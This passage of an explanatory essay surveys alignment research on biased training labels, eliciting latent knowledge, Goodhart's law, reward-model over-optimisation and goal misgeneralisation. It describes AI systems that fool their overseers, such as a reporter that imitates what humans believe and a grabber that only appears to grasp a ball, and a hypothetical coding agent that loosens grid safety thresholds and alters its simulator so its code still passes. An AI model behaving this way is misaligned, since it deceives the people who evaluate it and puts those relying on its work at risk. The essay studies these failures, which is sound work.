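The first two terms together are the improvement in predicting the label, which is never negative. The last term measures how the fuller predictor's output varies with the true target among people with the same x. If the output tends to fall as the target rises, the whole expression is positive and the extra input does harm. In the simplest case, developers should leave out an input if, after accounting for the other inputs, it is positively related to the label but negatively related to the target, or the reverse.

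Their main example is predicting crime from arrests. Suppose police catch 20% of offences in district A and 10% in district B, and one person from each district has two past arrests. The person from A has probably committed about 10 offences and the person from B about 20. Suppose also that the average is 10 offences in both districts, and that a person's future number of offences tends to fall halfway between their past number and the average. Then the person from A will commit about 10 more offences, leading to 2 arrests, and the person from B about 15, leading to 1.5. A model that takes district into account will correctly predict more arrests for the person from A, even though the person from B is likely to commit more offences.

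To put offences and arrests on one scale, we can convert the offences to arrests at an average catch rate of 15%, which gives 1.5 for A and 2.25 for B. The predictor that uses the district outputs 2 for A and 1.5 for B, which ranks them backwards and gives a mean squared error of 0.41. Without the district, it outputs 1.75 for both, which is still wrong but reduces the error to 0.16.

In their analysis of 25,918 real felony arrests, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offences because nobody can observe them all. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those from heavily policed areas offend less, but hurt if they assumed that those people offend sufficiently more. The arrest data can't show which assumption is right.

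For health costs, they could also measure the target. They trained two predictors of future cost on a version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, with synthetic values to protect patients' privacy. One predictor used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size, the predictor with fewer inputs selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. Developers who have only a biased label can therefore sometimes reduce the damage by choosing inputs carefully, but they need to know something about how the label was produced. If the label differs from the target only by independent noise, adding inputs generally helps, as the usual advice says.

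### Spotting a biased label early

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in a product that was already in wide use. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such bias before anyone trains the final predictor. Their method, AEquity, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. They train it on samples of different sizes from each group of patients and measure how quickly the reconstruction improves as the samples grow. From this they estimate how many examples the network needs to learn what each group looks like. If a label puts Black and White patients in the same risk category but the two groups need very different numbers of examples, the label may cover different kinds of patients in each group.

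They tested this on 1,024 patients from the health-cost data, about 3% of the total. In the high-risk group, with total costs as the label, the number of examples needed differed between Black and White patients by a factor of about 1.4 (0.47 on a log base 2 scale). With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Using this method would therefore lead to the same choice of label as the original study, with data from far fewer patients.

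The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers already knew which label was biased and had better candidates to compare it with. The result was less clear among low-risk patients, where all three labels showed significant differences. A label that was wrong in the same way for both groups would produce no difference between them, so the method would miss it. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify the cause of a difference, and that someone still has to supply a trustworthy label.

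### The diamond in the vault

The hospital's records happened to contain a better label, but one is less likely to be available when the labels are human judgements about things that people can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this difficulty with a thought experiment about a diamond in a guarded vault.

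The vault is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves, and its owner can't work out how to operate them all, so an AI system does it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve of. But some actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the resulting video looks just as good. Christiano and colleagues thought adding cameras was sensible but didn't want to rely on it, because the system would still be searching for plans that look good, and a powerful enough search might find ways to fool every camera.

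To predict that a hacked camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor must represent the hack in its calculations. The developers could therefore add a second output, called a reporter, that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple situations where people can be confident of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

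At least two reporters fit such training data. The direct translator reports where the diamond is according to the predictor's model of the world. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and outputs that. In simple situations the person is right, so the two agree. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake and the question is whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator's answer is "no" and the human simulator's is "yes".

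Suppose the developers ask 10,000 training questions. If people label all of them correctly, neither reporter makes any errors, so training on the labels doesn't favor the truthful one. If people get 100 wrong, the direct translator's truthful answers to those 100 count as errors, while the human simulator may make none. The simulator computes m(x), the label to expect for a given input, which is what training rewards.

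### Better labels and their limits

The developers need distinguishing cases here too, where an observer would be fooled but the labeller knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues considered having one person operate the vault, try to fool another, and then label what really happened. If the camera's software has 100 weaknesses, the operator might exploit one the observer never thinks of. A reporter that imitates this observer will then give the wrong answer and score worse than the direct translator.

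But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, one who checks all 100 weaknesses, would also fit those labels, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might gain knowledge during training faster than any practical assistant could explain it. Even if people adopted the predictor's model of the world, that model might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, which is the problem of ontology identification again.

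The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for proposals, and its *ELK prize results* gave an honourable mention to one that starts from two situations with identical camera views. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so the proposal is to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. This could rule out a pure human simulator, but a reporter could give different answers in the two situations without either being true.

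Christiano and colleagues rejected a strategy as soon as they could describe one plausible situation in which it failed. By that standard, none of their ways of collecting better data guarantees a truthful reporter. Their argument includes no estimate of how often training would produce an untruthful one. They thought it plausible at first sight that the most natural way to answer would be to translate the predictor's understanding. Networks tend to learn simple rules first, so the result depends heavily on whether translation is simpler than imitating a human's reasoning. They also looked for ways to make training favour the translator when both reporters fit the labels, but found objections to those too.

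### What experiments have tested

According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page by the research group EleutherAI, the most common way to find out what information a model holds is some version of asking it. Researchers have also looked inside models, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of their results. In 2022, Burns and colleagues found patterns in language models' internal activity that carry information about whether a statement is true, without using labelled answers. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell predicted from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true, even when the text was misleading. These results support the assumption that a model can contain information its answers don't express.

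In other work, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of the errors in those labels, but not all. This is encouraging, and it is also what we would expect from the averaging argument if scattered errors cancel out and systematic ones remain. But experimenters can measure such results only where they know the right answers, so they can't directly test whether a method would still give correct answers in cases that fool every human.

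Harris and colleagues ran a small test of learning from flawed feedback. They gave a language model one-digit sums with a user's proposed answer and trained it to judge whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily the evaluator could be swayed. If s was spread evenly over that range, agreeing with a wrong answer earned the same reward on average as rejecting it. In their method, each training example also described how suggestible the evaluator was. They then tested the model by describing an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, a description that never appeared in training.

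The rate of false agreement was 47.9% after ordinary training and 21.6% with the descriptions. With descriptions shuffled so they no longer matched the rewards, the rate was 47.6%, so the extra text alone didn't account for the improvement. But the method failed in three of nine runs. In a second experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles. The descriptions raised its even-handedness score from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the 82.0% it scored before this training.

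Models can therefore sometimes extrapolate from poor evaluators to a better one. But the experimenters chose the flaws themselves and could describe them accurately in every training example, whereas nobody knows which labels are wrong in the vault example.

### Would a system learn how its labellers err?

A similar dispute arose over *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner's proposal to train an agent by rewarding it for approaching diamonds. One reader objected that people would make mistakes when rewarding it. Suppose they judge 1,000 of the agent's actions and get 20 wrong in a predictable way. A rule based on diamonds matches 980 of the judgements, while a rule that models the labelling process matches all 1,000. Training would favour the second rule, for the same reason it favours the human simulator.

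Turner replied that the agent would already have a concept of diamond from its earlier training, but would never have observed anyone deciding on its rewards. He saw no reason for it to form a concept of how rewards were decided when it could already use its concept of diamond. He also revised the proposal to allow for occasional mistaken rewards, which he expected would at most weakly reinforce some unrelated habit, such as turning around near a wall. Another reader added that networks are bad at inferring the distant causes of their data and tend to memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead.

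The objector accepted part of this but pointed out that the agent doesn't need to model the whole labelling process. If people tend to mistake glass for diamond in bright light, the agent can fit every label by learning "approach diamonds, and glass in bright light", without any concept of a labeller. A real example comes from an early experiment on learning from human judgements, in which a system learned to hold a robotic grabber in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

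They also disagreed about how much a small advantage matters. If a rule's influence grows in proportion to the number of labels it matches, a rule that matches 1,000 ends up only 2% stronger than one that matches 980. If each of the 20 labels on which the rules differ doubles the first rule's relative influence, it ends up about a million times stronger. The objector had suggested this kind of exponential growth, but later said it was neither obvious nor essential to the argument. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR proof, the feature that got ahead early did grow exponentially, which held back the other feature. That would help Turner's diamond concept if it starts out ahead, at least while mistakes are rare.

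I expect the outcome to depend mainly on whether the mistakes have a simple pattern. Turner's reply is convincing for isolated slips, which a network can memorise or ignore, but much less convincing for a mistake that people make whenever the light is bright. His reply is also weaker for a language model, whose pretraining text probably includes descriptions of how people rate chatbots.

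## In what sense is this Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is about what happens when people act on a measure. A classifier that only sorts photographs doesn't act on anything, so the tank story is a borderline case at best. The law fits much better when a system searches for whatever its learned rule scores highest, which is what worried Soares.

### Money in the 1970s

In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. Each tended to target the measure of money that had followed national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. Charles Goodhart of the Bank of England told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In an encyclopedia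 entry reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The version people usually quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

The Bank's economists had equations that predicted how much money people and companies would hold, given incomes, prices and interest rates. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* fitted such equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and checked them against the next ten quarters. For M3, a broad measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, the prediction was too low in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. For M1, a narrower measure, only two of the ten errors were that large.

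Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, traced the surge in M3 to a narrowing gap between the interest rates banks charged on loans and paid on deposits. Until 1971 a cartel of the big banks fixed both rates, so the gap was the same throughout the data and the equations left it out. Then a reform ended the cartel, and the banks narrowed the gap as they competed for business. At times it became negative, and companies could profit by borrowing money just to deposit it. In one half-year M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30%. One of the Bank's main tools for restraining lending, a call for special deposits from the banks, narrowed the gap further. Data in which the gap never varied couldn't show its effect, much as photographs from two days couldn't show whether a network was using the weather.

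### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the name for any case in which optimisation causes the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It describes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The regressional one comes from noise. Suppose a developer wants good essays for a training set and picks the ones that a rater scored highest. The score M is the essay's true quality G plus the rater's error X. Let G and X be independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero and the same variance, say 1. Now take an essay with a score of 4. G and X play the same part in the sum, so on average each accounts for half of it, and the essay's expected quality is 2. In general,

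E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

If the error has three times the variance of the quality, the expected quality is only 1. A second, independent rater would give essays like this one an average score of 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, which would reveal the drop. Random label errors mostly cancel out when a system learns from many labels, but they don't cancel among the top scores, because a very high score is partly a sign that the rater was too generous. Any inexact measure has this problem. The developer should still pick the highest-scoring essays, since expected quality keeps rising with the score.

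Extremal failures happen when optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which the proxy was accurate. Suppose a painkiller gives d − 0.1d² units of relief at a dose of d milligrams, and the training data come from patients who took at most 1 mg. The rule "relief equals dose" is never off by more than 0.1 units on that data. But it predicts more relief from a larger dose, so a system that uses it to choose a dose will pick the largest one available. The best dose is 5 mg, 10 mg gives no relief, and anything above that makes the pain worse. The learned rule fails here because it is too simple, but Manheim and Garrabrant add that even the right rule for the observed range can fail outside it, for instance when the wind is stronger than a wind gauge can handle.

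In a causal failure, somebody changes the proxy without advancing the goal. For example, the purple ink that doctors draw around suspicious moles raised a skin-cancer program's risk estimates. A clinic could lower those estimates by wiping off the ink, but this would not help the patients.

Adversarial failures involve someone else with their own aims. Suppose a company trains a language model on only the 10% of web pages that an automatic quality score ranks highest. Some advertisers work out what raises the score and write their pages to match. If 1 in 1,000 pages is theirs before filtering and all of them get through, they make up 1 in 100 pages in the training set, so the company's filter has multiplied their share by ten. In the traditional example, the British in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

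### Does the tank story qualify?

Nobody used the tank network to change anything, so training optimised only the choice of rule. The proxy for detecting tanks was agreement with the labels, and the two are probably correlated across all the rules a network could learn. But the proxy can't distinguish between the highest-scoring rules, because "sunny means tank" and a real tank detector both classify all 200 photographs correctly. One could call this an extremal failure, since Manheim and Garrabrant include prediction outside the original sample in that category.

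The tank example lacks the real regularity that Goodhart's own case had. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend on the institutions of the time. Sales of wedding rings, for example, predict births a year or so later, and for good reason. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children anyway. Steele says that spurious regularities matter too but aren't the point of the law. The link between sunshine and tanks was spurious, and it didn't break under pressure, because it had never held beyond those two days.

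On Steele's reading, which is closer to what Goodhart meant, the tank story is a sampling mistake. The army could have fixed it by taking photographs on other days, whereas the Bank of England could not collect data on a competitive banking system before one existed. The story would become a clear case of Goodhart's law if the army relied on the detector and the enemy learned how it worked and then moved its tanks only on cloudy days.

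### Is the taxonomy too broad?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's original blog post on the four types, argues that the regressional type isn't Goodhart's law at all. If taller people are better at basketball on average, a coach who knows only the players' heights should pick the tallest. The coach may miss the best player, but using height to choose doesn't make it a worse guide to ability. The reply would reserve the name for failures beyond this unavoidable loss. It also argues that the adversarial type is too broad, because it could cover anything from inflated company accounts to a badly designed tax.

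Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had made clear in their paper that the adversarial type needed more work. He later argued that every failure involving several agents reduces to the single-agent types and is caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

The complaint about the regressional type is mostly right. In the essay example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all essays but only about 0.27 among those that score above 4, so selection does weaken the statistical relationship. But quality keeps rising, which isn't what people fear when they invoke the law. The practical case for keeping the four types together is that someone whose proxy has worked less well than expected needs to know which mechanism is responsible, because the remedies differ. A second rater helps with the essays, but a second model fitted to the same low doses would lead to the same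 overdose.

### When a system maximises its own rule

Soares gave another example of a misleading training set, in which real happy people have high ratings and real cases of pointless suffering have low ones. Every rating is correct, but the simplest rule that fits them may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. A system that acts on this rule might build animatronic figures that imitate happy people. Soares thought designers could easily forget to include such figures with a low rating, because their low value would seem too obvious to mention.

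A classifier with the same rule could sort holiday photographs for years without trouble. Suppose it misjudges one scene in a million. A held-out test, made of scenes that other people chose, would hardly ever catch a mistake. But if the scenes it misjudges are also the ones it rates highest, a system that chooses scenes by searching for the highest rating will find one of them every time.

Imitations that use little material score best because the rule ignores size and moral worth. Soares described outcomes by the number of happy-looking figures, their average size and their average moral worth. In ordinary life, nearly all such figures are people up to about two metres tall whose lives matter. Size and moral worth therefore barely vary in ordinary examples, and a rule that only counts figures fits them well. But a figure 20 centimetres tall takes a thousandth of the material of a two-metre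 one with the same proportions. A system with a fixed supply of material can multiply its score by a thousand by making figures that small, and raise it further by making them even smaller. Soares quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had said that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimising it will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

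Banning animatronics wouldn't change what the system is maximising. Soares expected it to use the nearest method still allowed, such as drugging people or, if its designers banned drugs too, stimulating the pleasure centres in people's brains.

In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to develop an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. As Soares recounts, the algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. This could not have happened in a simulation that included only the features people considered relevant. The result was harmless and involved no intent to cheat, but it shows that a search can use a variable its designers never thought to constrain.

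### When does more optimisation hurt?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a correlation between a proxy and a goal in ordinary data doesn't show that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal, but also that not every proxy becomes harmful.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) argue in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of over-optimising a proxy depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the proxy differs from the goal by an enormous amount. A heavy-tailed error produces such differences far more often than a normally distributed one. They call the law weak when over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.

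Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed the error to depend on the goal and added a benign form. They model optimisation as keeping only the options whose proxy value is above a threshold, then raising the threshold towards its limit:

| Form | What happens to the expected goal | Conditions that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| None | It reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Heavy-tailed goal, independent light-tailed error |
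| Benign | It reaches its maximum, although the proxy's correlation with it falls to zero | Normally distributed goal and error |
| Weak | It stays below some ceiling short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum | Exponentially distributed goal, heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where the goal is small |

The essays are a benign case. For normal distributions, the expected goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is close to

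m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. With equal variances and no covariance, this is half of m, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi require the goal to vary more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive whatever the covariance. Independent errors don't need that condition. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25 and higher scores mean worse essays. But that proxy would have been negatively correlated with quality from the start, so nobody would have had a reason to choose it.

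In their strong example, by contrast, one choice of settings makes the goal average 1 over all options but only about 0.0001 among those scoring above 100. Nearly all of these high scores come from the error, which is largest where the goal is close to zero. This resembles the animatronics, where the easiest way to get a high count is to give up what matters. The example only proves that such cases are possible, and Majka and El-Mhamdi say that researchers still need to find out how common heavy tails are in real applications.

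If we treat training as a search among rules, the tank story shows the weak form of Goodhart's law. Suppose training returns the weather rule half the time and a real tank detector the other half. Both score perfectly on the labels, but the expected accuracy on new photographs is 75% (the average of 50% and 100%), and searching harder doesn't raise it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that a trained system has a second gap of this kind, because training doesn't fully achieve even its own objective.

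### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) considered an extremely capable agent that maximises a fixed objective defined over outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

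They proved a lower bound on how many bits of information about the designers' preferences a safe objective must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ W)

V is the lowest acceptable level of performance, and W is roughly what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities V and W. p is the agent's chance of bringing about the particular outcome that is easiest for it to achieve. When p is small, the designers must describe many safe outcomes to be reasonably sure that the agent can reach one of them.

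Suppose V is 0.5, W is 0.01 and p is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. Judging which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit, so the objective would take at least 2.3 million judgements, which a large company could collect. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be millions or billions of terabytes, because a single outcome for the coding agent is a full record of everything it will observe. The theorem doesn't establish by itself that a safe objective is out of reach, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured.

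The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. An extended version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. People and trained models generalise much more flexibly, and Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

Another of their results, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging and needs only a mild condition. However few bits the designers can supply, some objective within that limit is better than no information, as long as the agent optimises it only moderately.

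### Measuring it in reward models

Researchers can observe over-optimisation directly with reward models. In 2022 Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained a proxy on its preferences, and then optimised against the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the gold score first rose with the square root of the distance between the optimised model and the original one, then fell. Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because with such noise the gold score would have kept rising, as it does for the essays.

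Aouad and colleagues then worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the distance from the original model, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The K part comes from ordinary selection. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and picking the best of N answers moves a model a distance of about log N − 1. The M part arises because, in this model, comparisons carry no information about answers that don't appear in them, so a small dataset limits how many candidates anyone can usefully choose among. Their advice is to let K grow with log M and no faster. If data is the limit, doubling the gain takes about the fourth power of the number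 of comparisons, which would mean going from 600 to about 130 billion.

To test the part about M, they had a gold model with 70 billion parameters judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the results. Each proxy then picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies, at least when the gold model's judgements contained no noise. With either curve, each further gain takes far more data than the last.

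The theorem gives an upper bound on the gain but doesn't explain why the gold score should fall when optimisation goes too far. The experiments also use a large model as the judge, so they measure how far one proxy departs from another rather than from what people want. They select among finished answers instead of training a model to write better ones. Aouad and colleagues name such training as a next step, along with using human preferences.

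## How does a wrong rule become a wrong goal?

A wrong rule becomes a wrong goal when an agent acts on it and stays competent in situations where the rule and the designers' intention diverge. When Soares wrote about such systems in 2015, he had only thought experiments. Researchers have since trained small game-playing agents that skilfully pursue the wrong goal, even though every reward they received in training was correct.

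### Clumsy failures and competent ones

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may lose its skill. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced this failure and a more worrying one in the same agent. Another team had trained it to move around a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed every time. It earned reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. A partner that knew the order was often present during training, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

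When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the partner past all the obstacles and kept collecting penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following and look for the right order itself.

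Following the bad partner is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. A trained agent's learned objective is the goal it steers towards, as shown by its behaviour in new situations. Under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, the agent must still be capable of the intended task, and its behaviour must fit some other goal. The agent with the inverted view doesn't qualify, because its behaviour didn't fit any goal.

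The reward in this example was right, unlike the reward for the robot vacuum that could empty its bag and collect the same dust again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the vacuum's kind of problem goal misspecification. The two problems differ in how the agent scores on its own training reward, since the vacuum would earn a great deal of it while the sphere agent lost reward.

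### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple arcade game. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. The game generates its levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. An agent that ran to the right-hand end therefore earned the same reward as one that looked for the coin.

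Langosco and colleagues tested the agent on new levels with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. But it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin probably had some influence. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it.

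"Run right" and "run to the wall" both explain what the agent did. To find out which was correct, the researchers made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so "run right" was the better description.

Their training method also uses a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Training uses these estimates to adjust the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different stand-ins for the coin. A developer who tried to infer the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

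An agent's own success can also create the new situation. In another game that Shah and colleagues tested, agents collect apples and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained one agent on rounds of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In rounds of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on rounds of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it went back to collecting apples.

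### How rare is too rare?

The 2% result suggests that a few distinguishing cases can be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when there are too few. Their main example is a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner where the cheese usually is. Each maze layout is a level, and a policy specifies how the mouse acts in every situation. A policy's return is the total reward it collects, with later rewards counting for less. We can scale the return to run from 0 to 1.

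A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal loses more than a set amount, C, of the true return. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in deployment. The danger arises when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

Real training stops before it reaches the best possible average return, within some allowed shortfall ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if α is at most ε, some policy passes training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, where it loses more than β × C of the true return.

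Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 of every 1,000 training mazes, and reaching it is worth 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner finds the cheese in the other 999. Then suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 9 out of 10 mazes after deployment:

loss in training = 0.001 × 1 = 0.001

loss in deployment = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

If training stops once the average return is within 0.001 of the best possible, it can produce this mouse. A held-out test of 100 mazes from the same source probably wouldn't help, because about nine times out of ten it would include no distinguishing maze (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

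The theorem shows only that training can end this way. A mouse that looks for cheese passes too, and which of the two a network is more likely to learn depends on influences the theorem doesn't cover, such as the simplicity bias. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result for the case where no training situation distinguishes two goals. If both goals have the same best policies throughout training, even perfect training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong one.

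### Training on the worst mazes

One failure in 1,000 mazes hardly affects an average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore proposed training against an adversary, a program that looks for the mazes in which the agent has the most regret:

regret = best possible return in the maze − the agent's return

The agent then trains on those mazes to reduce its largest regret, an objective called minimax expected regret. The adversary would give the mouse that runs to the corner only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's average regret would rise from 0.001 to 1, which is large enough to affect training.

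They proved that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original training data. The policy can observe the maze it is in, so some policy does as well as possible in every maze, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of mazes, including the one in deployment.

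The adversary selects mazes for high regret, not just low returns. This matters because an adversary that selected for low returns could pick mazes in which walls block off the cheese, whereas regret in those mazes is zero because no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting for low returns, in most runs about 80% of the mazes in the adversary's collection were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The agents didn't become competent in mazes of either kind.

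The guarantee holds only if the adversary can generate every kind of level the agent will meet and the developers can train on those levels. The reward must also be correct in the rare cases, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. This is easy when the goal is to reach cheese but can be hard elsewhere. In the diamond-in-the-vault example, people give wrong labels exactly when someone has fooled them. An adversary that measured regret by those labels would search for such cases and use them to train the model out of answering truthfully.

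Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes produced agents that ran to the corner unless the share was around 10%. In a second game, where the mouse can go for the cheese or for a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent the wrong goal. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods tested avoided the wrong goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares.

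The strongest method worked in all three games at every share tested above zero. But it used a separate algorithm to calculate the best possible return in each maze, and developers won't have such an algorithm for most real tasks. A more realistic version estimates the best possible return using the highest return so far. In the third game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. Agents rarely got a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary probably underestimated their regret there.

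Longer training reduces ε, so by the theorem it should leave less room for the wrong goal. In the dish game, the researchers extended ordinary training from 200 million steps to 1,500 million. At a share of 1 in 1,000 the agent gradually stopped going for the dish, but at lower shares the extra training helped little.

These thresholds depend heavily on the details of the game. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had given the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to make the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust at low shares. This fits Hermann and colleagues' earlier finding that networks favour easily available features. So neither the 2% from CoinRun nor the 10% from the corner game is a safe figure for another task.

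### Predicting a goal from an agent's training

If developers knew which goal an agent would acquire, they could look in advance for cases that distinguish it from the intended goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict agents' behaviour from their training history. They trained 12 agents in small mazes, each to find one object, such as a red cross or a blue diamond. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each to find a different second object, which gave 108 agents including the original 12.

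The researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. Training had never rewarded a choice between two such objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

Their choices were quite consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. This figure is an average over 298 agents, counting 190 more whose training included a distracting second object.

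Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more in one of their mazes, where an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both teams used image networks and the same training algorithm, so a general rule such as "shape matters more than colour" predicts little without the details of the pictures.

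Goals from early training also persisted. An agent trained to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the red cross did. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and limited how much it learned to prefer the new one. This resembles gradient starvation.

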